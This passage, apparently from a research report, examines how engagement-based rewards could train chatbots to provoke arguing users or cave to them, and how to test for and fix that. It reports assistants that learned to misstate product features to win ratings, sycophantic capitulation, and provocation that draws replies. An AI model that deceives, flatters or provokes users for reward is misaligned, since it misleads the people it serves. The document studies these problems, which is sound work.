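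A test should also vary the wording of the pushback. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tested three small models with twelve new wordings of the same pressure. On average, each model collapsed less often under the new wordings than under the original, by 13 to 29 percentage points depending on the model. A result based on one phrase, such as "That's completely false", might not generalise to other objections. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) keeps the objection fixed and varies the opening before it, using, for example, an appeal to authority or an expression of despair. A test of escalation could use an insult as the opening, to see whether the reward model favours provocation more when the user is already angry.

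A gap in scores can be turned into a rough prediction about behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model, and every provoking answer scores D more than every holding one, then training that reached its optimum would multiply the odds of provoking rather than holding by

e^(D/β).

The first section's invented reply rates, 70% for provoking and 50% for holding, give a D of 0.2. If β is 0.1, the odds of provoking rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so a model that had provoked users in 2% of such disputes would do so in about 13%. This calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, but real training usually stops short of it.

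A developer could also show the same answers to people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) did this for other features, such as jargon. It collected human preferences on 100 pairs of responses for each feature and measured how often the reward model disagreed with the majority. If people preferred the calm defence and the reward model preferred the taunt, the developer would have a clear warning.

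This test is precise and takes little compute, but few outsiders can run it because companies rarely publish their reward models. The test has to use the full reward, including any separate penalty for rudeness.

### Copies trained on different signals

To find out whether a signal produces escalation, a developer can train several copies of one model, each on a different signal, such as replies, the number of words users write, return visits or thumbs feedback. Another copy should be trained without any engagement signal. Everything else should stay the same, including the other rewards and the amount of training. Pang and colleagues compared signals on BlenderBot, but they reranked responses instead of training the model and did not examine disputes separately.

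Comparing assistants already on the market can't isolate the effect of their training rewards, because they differ in too many other ways. Parikh found that six of the 17 manner codes varied by company, even though every model received the same messages. For example, Anthropic's models held their position while naming the user's feelings in 77% of the original conversations, against an average of 41%. A company can make a fairer comparison by testing saved versions of its own assistant from just before and just after engagement training.

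The number of responses needed depends on the size of the difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each copy needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

responses, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of escalation. For Pang and colleagues' rates of unfriendly responses, 9% and 12.5%, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0819 + 0.1094)/0.001225 ≈ 1,200.

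They judged 200 per signal.

| Rates to tell apart | Responses needed from each copy |
|---|---|
| 2% and 10% | 130 |
| 9% and 12.5% | 1,200 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |

Coding errors increase the number of responses needed. If the coder caught 80% of unfriendly responses and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, true rates of 9% and 12.5% would be measured as 11.8% and 14.4%. The developer would then need about 2,600 responses from each copy. Several replies from one conversation also provide less information than the same number from separate conversations, because an assistant that has been rude once may well be rude again. Training also involves chance, so even 1,200 responses from a single copy could give a precise measurement of a fluke. A developer should therefore train each kind of copy more than once.

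### Who plays the resistant user?

Testing the trained copies requires a user who argues back. A fixed script makes the copies easiest to compare, but it can't react, so its third message would be the same whether the assistant had apologised or sneered. Simulated users can react. *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) used them to stage 500 five-turn conflicts for each pairing of an assistant with a simulated user. A judge model then scored how the user had changed, from −2 (newly hostile, or refusing to communicate) through 0 (repeating grievances) to +2 (calmer, or working on a solution). Any negative score counted as escalation.

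The table gives the share of conversations that escalated when the assistants had ordinary instructions.

| Assistant | Qwen2.5-1.5B as user | Qwen3-4B as user | Llama-3.1-8B as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.4% | 26.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.6% | 34.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.8% | 18.4% | 83.8% |

With the most resistant user, 64% to 84% of conversations escalated according to one judge, and 76% to 86% according to a second. Telling the assistant to acknowledge feelings, avoid blame and ask questions before giving advice lowered the first judge's figures to between 56% and 76%.

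These numbers measure the user's hostility, not the assistant's, so a patient assistant would get −2 if the user became abusive anyway, and an assistant that insulted a user would score well if the user then calmed down. The users were also mostly complaining about other people. In one published example, a manager is furious with an employee who missed a deadline, and comes closest to pushing back on the assistant by remarking that its list of questions sounds too scripted. Sun and colleagues also wrote a prompt for judging the assistant's faults, such as endorsing humiliation or introducing hostile language, but they report no results from it.

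The other weakness is how Sun and colleagues defined "resistance". They gave all three simulated users the same instructions and labelled them low, medium or high in resistance according to which model played them. Changing that model changed both the assistants' escalation rates and their ranking. Mistral-7B had the fewest escalations of any assistant with the medium-resistance user and the most with the high-resistance one. A developer comparing trained copies could reach opposite conclusions depending on which simulated user it picked.

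Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) control the user's resistance more directly in *BayesBench*. Their simulated users describe a social conflict taken from Reddit, and instructions make them neutral, apologetic or defensive while the facts stay the same. The defensive user pushes back when criticised, challenges the AI for siding against them, and gets more frustrated if it keeps disagreeing. Simulated users tended to become agreeable as the conversation went on, so Samanta and colleagues added firmer reminders after the third turn, telling the defensive user to stay frustrated.

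BayesBench also uses a language model to check the assistant's messages for 12 behaviours. In cases where Reddit had blamed the user, this model judged 72% of the assistants' supportive or user-favouring behaviours unjustified by the evidence when the user was defensive, compared with 56% when the user was apologetic. The 12 behaviours are useful for measuring capitulation and amplification, but the closest to escalation is "gentle pushback". In each conversation, the same model played both the user and the assistant. A developer testing trained copies should have one separate model play the user for all of them, because otherwise each copy would argue with a different user.

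A simulated user has to react as people do, and models vary in how well they do this. One GPT-based simulated user that Huang tested pushed back 27.1% of the time, whether the assistant had challenged its position or endorsed it. It mainly objected when the assistant was wrong, even if that meant disputing the opinion it was supposed to hold. Two simulated users based on Claude models responded to disagreement much as real people did, but pushed back far more often overall. A developer should therefore check a simulated user against logs of real conversations before relying on it.

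Simulated users are especially bad at imitating people who leave, which matters when the training signal is whether people keep talking. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, compared them with real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service whose sales agent was a chatbot. Among customers who eventually didn't buy, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated messages written for the same points in the same conversations. Telling the simulated customers that they could lose interest made them less keen in general, but it mostly affected those standing in for buyers. An assistant trained with such users could learn to apply pressure because they don't leave in response.

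*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simulated user can turn into a different person depending on how the assistant treats it. The model playing the user fills in whatever the user's description leaves out, and it might give someone in a shouting match a history of quarrelling. The provoked and calmly treated users would then differ in more than their treatment. The paper suggests asking simulated users about things the conversation couldn't have changed. If 30% of the provoked users and 15% of the others said they had once quit a job after an argument (invented figures), the two groups would no longer be comparable.

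### A randomised trial with live users

Testing with real users avoids these problems. The simplest trial would randomly assign people to differently trained copies of the chatbot. Comparing only the people who went on to argue would be a mistake, because a provocative copy might start more arguments, including with people who would normally stay calm. The arguing users in the two groups would then no longer be alike.

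A better design is to wait until a user first objects and then randomly assign how the assistant replies. The analysis should include every user from that point on, even those who leave. To rule out differences in accuracy, the replies should make the same claim for the same reasons and differ only in manner.

Deliberately insulting people who came for help would be hard to justify. A trial could instead test milder replies, such as a blunt defence and a warm one, on volunteers who know that the assistant's manner may vary. If an assistant already escalates sometimes, the company could replace those replies with calm ones for a random half of users, so that nobody gets a worse reply than they would have had anyway. The social media experiment used a similar design, hiding toxic posts from a random half of its participants.

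*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured what participants did and also counted the share of the model's responses that contained at least one of eight manipulative cues. A trial of escalation should likewise code the replies that people received, in case the blunt and warm versions turned out nearly the same.

The trial should record replies, return visits and thumbs feedback, then measure wellbeing and regret some time later, because feelings during a conversation can be a poor guide to its lasting effects. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a randomised study in which an AI that sought a relationship with users improved their mood at first. The benefit shrank over repeated sessions, and their long-term wellbeing did not improve. In the later survey, researchers could ask people whether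 they wish they had ended the conversation sooner and whether they now think they were right. They should also test what people believe about the disputed fact, because those who were misled may have no regrets.

Other chatbot studies suggest how long to wait before measuring outcomes. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) used distress after seven days as its main outcome, and *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) followed up with participants four weeks after the study ended. The 2026 study also set its main outcome and sample size in advance, which matters for a trial with many possible outcomes because one of them will probably look significant by chance.

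More people drop out of a study when the follow-up survey comes later. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey of Character.AI users, only 37.1% completed the follow-up. In another invented example, 400 people in the calm group of a trial answer the later survey but only 300 in the blunt group do, and 20% of each regret the conversation. The two manners would look equally harmless. But if the 100 missing people stayed away because they were still annoyed, the true figure for the blunt group would be 40%. Researchers therefore need to reach people who have stopped using the assistant, which is possible, since 108 of the 439 people who completed the Character.AI follow-up had given up chatbots altogether.

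## Which training objectives would remove the incentive to escalate?

The obvious ways to discourage an assistant from provoking users tend to encourage it to give in to them, as raising the thumbs weight did in the first section's example. A proposed objective should therefore not reward the assistant for either provoking or agreeing with a user who insists that Edinburgh is the capital of the United Kingdom.

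The simplest change is to leave engagement signals out of the reward. Meta partly did this when it used predictions of user behaviour only to choose training examples for its character chatbots. But a developer that leaves these signals out loses useful information about what people want, and may still choose between finished versions by how long people use them. Most proposals keep some record of how users react but change how it counts towards the reward.

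### Counting only friendly replies

Selecting for joyful replies made BlenderBot milder, so a developer might count only replies that sound pleased, or subtract points for replies that sound displeased. The table splits the first section's invented reply rates by tone, and the split is also invented.

| Response | Pleased replies | Displeased replies | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitulate | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
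| Hold | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Provoke | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

If the training objective counts only pleased replies from users, provoking them becomes the lowest-scoring response and capitulating the highest. The change therefore removes the incentive to escalate, but it rewards the chatbot for giving in when users argue back.

Subtracting points for complaints gives the developer a weight to adjust. Suppose the score is

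all replies − c × displeased replies.

Provoking scores highest when c is below about 0.51, and capitulating scores highest above that. Holding never scores highest, because half of the people who reply to a calm, correct answer are complaining about it. If only a fifth of them complained, holding would score highest for any c between about 0.38 and 1.67. The result depends on how people react to a calm correction after they have objected, which the published experiments haven't measured.

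The classifier also has to recognise displeasure, which is hard when a user just writes "SHORTER". When Williams and colleagues filtered out harmful conversations, training still moved the model towards behaviour the filter missed.

Even a perfect classifier of tone would not show whether a complaint should count against the chatbot's answer. It should count only if the answer was wrong, but users can complain about right and wrong answers in exactly the same words, so the developer needs some way to check the answer itself.

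### Rewarding a finished task

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, put such a check into the reward. For a whole conversation, it is

reward = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity.

Task success compares the final answer with a known solution, for instance to a maths problem. The middle term is a penalty for each word that the user has to read or write. The developer sets the penalty per word, λ, and the total penalty cannot exceed 1. Interactivity is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was. To score a single response, the method has a simulated user continue the conversation for a few turns, repeats this several times, and averages the results.

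Suppose that in the London dispute λ is 0.001, and capitulating, holding and provoking lead to conversations of 200, 400 and 900 tokens with interactivity scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 (all invented). Capitulating gets no credit for the task, so it scores 0 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. Holding scores 1 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, and provoking scores 1 − 0.9 + 0.8 = 0.9. Holding scores highest, so the objective passes both tests in this example. Capitulating would score highest if there were no known solution to award task credit for.

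However, the task score doesn't penalise rudeness, since an assistant that shouts "London" has still given the right answer. Only the length penalty discourages a quarrel, and at this λ it stops growing once a conversation reaches 1,000 tokens. It also depends on tokens rather than turns, so a one-line taunt incurs a smaller penalty than a careful explanation. And many disputes, such as whether to forgive a partner, have no known solution. If the developer used the user's own verdict instead, giving in to the user would count as success and score 1.3.

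Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way on document editing, coding and maths, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. On the maths problems, accuracy rose from 11.0% to 16.5% while the average conversation shrank from 3,400 tokens to 2,370. They then had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. So an assistant can please people while taking up less of their time, which training on a continuation signal would tend to penalise. But everyone had to take at least eight turns, so the study doesn't show whether people would have stopped sooner.

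None of these users was disputing a correct answer. The nearest evidence is one participant's complaint that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". The trained model asked more questions, including unnecessary ones. In a separate test, it answered 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. Asking users what they mean is a reasonable first response to an objection, but an assistant could also do it to avoid taking a position.

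*CollabBench* (2026) also combines a reward for the finished task with one for each step of the conversation. The step reward covers both how often an agent communicates and how well, to discourage frequent messages that contain little information.

### Asking again after the consequences are known

When there is no answer key, later events may show whether the advice was good. A user who wins the argument about Edinburgh might give a thumbs up, then lose a quiz the next day and wish the assistant had kept its answer.

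*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a method called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so a language model simulates what the user would do and what would happen next. The evaluator, also a language model during training, rates the conversation only after seeing the simulated outcome. That outcome must not depend on what the assistant claimed, or the assistant could earn a good rating by giving an attractive but false picture of the future.

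Liang and colleagues mainly tested this on shopping advice. The assistant knew the features of three products, and the simulated customer didn't. Training on immediate ratings made customers more satisfied but their purchases worse, because the assistant learned to say that products had features they lacked. Training on hindsight ratings improved both satisfaction and purchases.

They then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people. Each person asked an assistant about products, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

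| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so an ordinary satisfaction survey would have missed the harm.

These people weren't arguing, but training on hindsight ratings should reduce the incentive to give in whenever the user later finds out the truth. On a public test of sycophancy where lower scores are better, the model trained on hindsight ratings scored 0.667, compared with 0.685 before training and 0.700 after training on immediate ratings. The improvement is small, though the training data contained only shopping conversations.

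Feedback given in hindsight is less useful when the user never learns the truth. Someone may believe for years that Edinburgh is the capital, and Claude users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Simulating the outcome could reveal the mistake, but only if the model running the simulation has the right answer.

The method also might do little to discourage provocation. A user who learns that a rude assistant was right may forgive the rudeness, and the assistant would then get a good hindsight rating for a response that insulted the user. The developer could ask users separately about the advice and how the assistant gave it.

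### Surveys and quality scores

Social media companies have long used other measures alongside engagement to rank content. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, universities and a research institute. The evidence comes from public documents, leaks and the participants' own experience, and it concerns feeds, not chatbots.

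One common measure is a survey about a particular item, such as whether a post was worth the user's time. Five of the seven platforms already used such surveys. A platform asks a random sample of users, so that it doesn't rely on the few who choose to leave ratings. It then trains a model to predict what everyone else would have answered. The predictions can be weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, which means the model explained about 4% of the variation.

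A survey after a dispute would probably penalize provocation, since few people think a quarrel with a chatbot was worth their time. But users told they were right about Edinburgh would probably be satisfied, so surveys have the same weakness as thumbs feedback on the second test.

Quality scores are more promising because they don't depend on who reads the text. Paid raters or a trained classifier might score a social media post for toxicity or for how informative it is. A chatbot developer could similarly score each response for accuracy and civility, whatever the user thought of it. The chatbot would lose points for accuracy if it capitulated and for civility if it provoked the user. It is hard to make such scores reliable, particularly when a dispute concerns values.

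Some platforms also treat approval from people who usually disagree with each other as a sign of quality. This is harder to apply to a chatbot because each response normally goes to only one person. A developer could ask people on both sides of an issue to rate the same answer, but a factually accurate answer shouldn't be penalized because mistaken people dislike it.

Using quality signals may reduce engagement at first even if it increases engagement later. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, and watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. By three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook did the reverse, removing some quality signals from a random group's feeds. After a month those users were more active on most measures, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. A company that tested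 a calmer chatbot for only a week or two might reject it for losing engagement that would have come back.

Cunningham and colleagues also report that ranking changes seldom affect overall satisfaction or wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to detect. A company could therefore add quality scores, find no change in wellbeing, and still not know whether the scores had helped.

### Not rewarding changes to the user

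Another approach is to consider what caused the engagement. If people reply to a taunt because it made them angry, the assistant has earned its reward by changing the user. Two proposals are meant to remove the incentive to do this.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, consider a recommender that can raise engagement by making people's tastes easier to satisfy. At each step t, their objective is to maximise the expected value of

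r(uₜ) + ν₁ r(u₀) + ν₂ r(uₜʳᵃⁿᵈ).

Each r is the value of the item the user has just chosen, judged by a different set of preferences:

- uₜ is what the user wants now, after the recommender has influenced them, so r(uₜ) is ordinary engagement.
- u₀ is what they wanted at the start.
- uₜʳᵃⁿᵈ is what they would want now if they had been getting random recommendations, which stands in for how their tastes would have changed naturally.
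- ν₁ and ν₂ are weights set by the developer. Carroll and colleagues gave all three terms equal weight.

An item that appeals only to tastes the recommender has created gets reward from the first term but little from the other two. Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose tastes shifted in response to the recommendations. The table shows each term's total over a run.

| Whose preferences judge the items | Trained on engagement alone | Trained on all three terms |
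|---|---|---|
| The user's now | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The user's after natural change | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The first recommender served the tastes it had created but had almost no value when judged by the user's original ones. The second did well on all three measures but got 30% less engagement, which a company might be reluctant to give up. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built an environment that rewarded manipulation, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about real products.

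In a quarrel, the objective would depend partly on whether the user would have valued the taunt before it made them angry. Suppose a taunt scores 0.7 by the angry user's standard but 0.1 by each of the other two, while a calm defence scores 0.5 by each of the three. The taunt then totals 0.9 and the calm defence 1.5, so the objective passes the first test.

The second test is harder, because the user believed the answer was Edinburgh from the start. If we judge by the user's initial views, an assistant that agrees may look better than one that corrects them. The natural-change term might help if the user would otherwise have looked up the answer. Carroll and colleagues recognise the general problem and say they don't want a system that tries to keep people's preferences fixed.

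*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes an objective that neither rewards nor punishes changes in the user. The developer first decides which parts of the world are "delicate", meaning hard to specify a right state for and easy to manipulate harmfully, such as a person's political beliefs. The system then gets credit for the effects of its actions except those that pass through the delicate part. To calculate this, the developer scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have after some default action.

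The paper illustrates this with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path for a reward of 10. Under a path-specific objective, the agent scores the short path as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains nothing and it takes the long way for a reward of 1. But if the person falls into the river by accident, the agent uses the short path.

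For a chatbot, the delicate part could be the user's anger. In the invented example, provoking raises the reply rate 20 points above holding. If 15 of those points came from making people angrier, the objective would reward the taunt only for the other five, which might come, for example, from people who reply out of curiosity. That would leave a small incentive to provoke. The chatbot could also still exploit the anger of users who arrive in a bad mood, just as the agent uses a path that happens to be clear.

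Whether the objective discourages capitulation depends on what else the developer treats as delicate. Agreeing with users earns thumbs-ups partly by making them feel good, so excluding every effect on mood would also remove much of the reward for flattery. But clear explanations please people too, so the assistant might have little left to learn from. If users' beliefs were also delicate, the assistant would get no credit for persuading them that the capital is London, and it would need a separate reward for correct answers.

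Farquhar and colleagues also tried the objective in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. It slowed the drift in users' tastes but didn't stop it, with little loss of accuracy. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their tastes. Likewise, an assistant with no incentive to annoy people may still annoy them by accident.

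The calculation is also difficult in practice. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone can't identify these effects beyond a single step. A developer would need a simulated user who gets angry the way real users do.

### Training on blunt users and mixed feedback

Developers can also show a model how to respond to difficult users. For *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (June 2026), Cheung and Yang had GPT-4o rewrite about 3,000 examples from public chatbot conversations so that the users were blunt, sceptical and resistant to social pressure, and the assistant's replies were warm and calming. They then trained four models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters to imitate the replies.

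Training a model to meet bluntness with calm seems a direct remedy for escalation, but Cheung and Yang were studying a different question, whether warmth makes models more willing to help with harmful requests. Their method generally reduced harmful responses compared with ordinary warmth training, although only three of the eight comparisons on the main dataset were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The models also lost between 1.5 and 3.9 points of accuracy on a general knowledge test.

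Cheung and Yang did not measure whether the models stayed calm or kept correct answers when users objected. One published response suggests that refusing harmful requests is a poor substitute for those measures. Asked how to torture someone, the trained model apologised, said it wasn't sure what the user meant and offered to help if they could say more. For one set of prompts, the automatic test counted a response as safe if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", which an assistant might also say before giving up a correct answer. Cheung and Yang also cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training for warmth raised sycophancy by 11 percentage points. Training on calm replies could therefore fail to teach an assistant to keep correct answers unless the examples show it doing so.

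Another option is to be more selective about what the model learns from objections. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, have a language model split each user's comment into separate points and sort them into three groups:

- A "Fix" is something that every valid answer to the original question would have to satisfy, such as a factual correction. The model learns it as default behaviour.
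- A "Spec" is a compatible preference that a valid answer could ignore, such as a request for a cooking analogy. A second component learns when to apply it.
- A "Null" gives no reliable direction, and the model doesn't learn to follow it. Examples are bare reactions, unrelated requests and demands that conflict with the task.

The method doesn't reward a model for getting a reply, so it gives no incentive to taunt users into responding. It also limits the effect of mere insistence. "That's completely false" only expresses a reaction, so it should be sorted as a Null. Under the sorting instructions, a user's request for something is not evidence that the original question required it. "It's Edinburgh" is harder to sort. A model that knows the capital is London should discard it, but a model that is unsure might sort it as a Fix and learn the mistake. A request to stop being sarcastic might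 count only as a Spec, since a sarcastic answer can still be correct.

Sorting matters because real feedback is messy. For Qwen3-8B, one of the two models Li and colleagues trained, only 19.4% of the points from real users were Fixes and 37.7% were Nulls. They also found that the first feedback was fully usable in 50.4% of tasks with real users, compared with 97.0% with simulated users. A method tested only on simulated complaints would therefore look better than it is.

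With simulated feedback, the method raised Qwen3-8B's average score on a benchmark from 49.2 to 55.9. With real feedback, both models followed instructions better, but their responses to held-out user queries improved only slightly. These benchmarks measure general performance, and a test of the method on disputes would need to include users who are confidently wrong.

### What prompting alone achieved

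A developer can also leave the training objective alone and use a prompt to tell the assistant how to behave. The calming prompt that Sun and colleagues tested drew on nonviolent communication, a framework for resolving conflict. With the most resistant simulated user, it reduced the share of conversations in which the user became more hostile by 7 to 8 percentage points based on one judge model's ratings and by 9 to 12 based on the other's, with margins of error of about 5 or 6 points. With the moderately resistant user, the reductions were 0.8 to 6 points based on the first judge's ratings.

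Fewer escalations didn't always mean more reconciliations. When Llama 3.1 8B was the assistant, most of the drop in escalations came from users who repeated their grievances instead of getting angrier, whereas with Mistral 7B, most of it came from users who calmed down.

The prompt would need changes before it could handle disputes about facts. It tells the assistant not to introduce hostility, which should help with the first test, but also that its role is "not to judge who is right". That is sensible when the assistant hears one side of a family argument, but it encourages evasion when the dispute is about a fact such as the capital of the United Kingdom.

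Wu and colleagues also tried prompting the original model to ask clarifying questions. This raised its maths accuracy from 11.0% to 12.5%, compared with 16.5% for their best trained version. In the study with real people, participants spent more time with the prompted model than with the unprompted one, and one complained that it kept asking the same questions.

Prompts are easy to change, but changing them doesn't remove an incentive. If a developer kept training on a signal that rewarded provocation, the training would encourage the behavior the prompt was meant to prevent.

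### Company commitments and laws

In August 2025 OpenAI said in a post called *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. When OpenAI announced plans for advertising in January 2026, it repeated that it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

Taken at face value, this commitment removes one reason to prolong an argument. But the August post also said that OpenAI looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and return rates had favoured the GPT-4o update that it withdrew. The commitment is therefore more reassuring that ChatGPT won't provoke users than that it won't give in to them.

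Early laws on companion chatbots focus on disclosure and safety. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, has similar requirements and also requires companies to remind children at least every three hours to take a break. An early draft of the California bill would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". That provision would have covered continuation signals almost by name, but legislators removed it before the bill passed.

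Outsiders can test whether a chatbot displays the required reminders and how it responds to objections and goodbyes, but they can't tell from its behaviour which signals the developer used to train it or to choose between versions. A company could let an independent auditor run the matched-answer test on its full reward and examine the criteria used to choose each release. The auditor could then report, without publishing the reward model, whether provoking or capitulating scored higher than holding.
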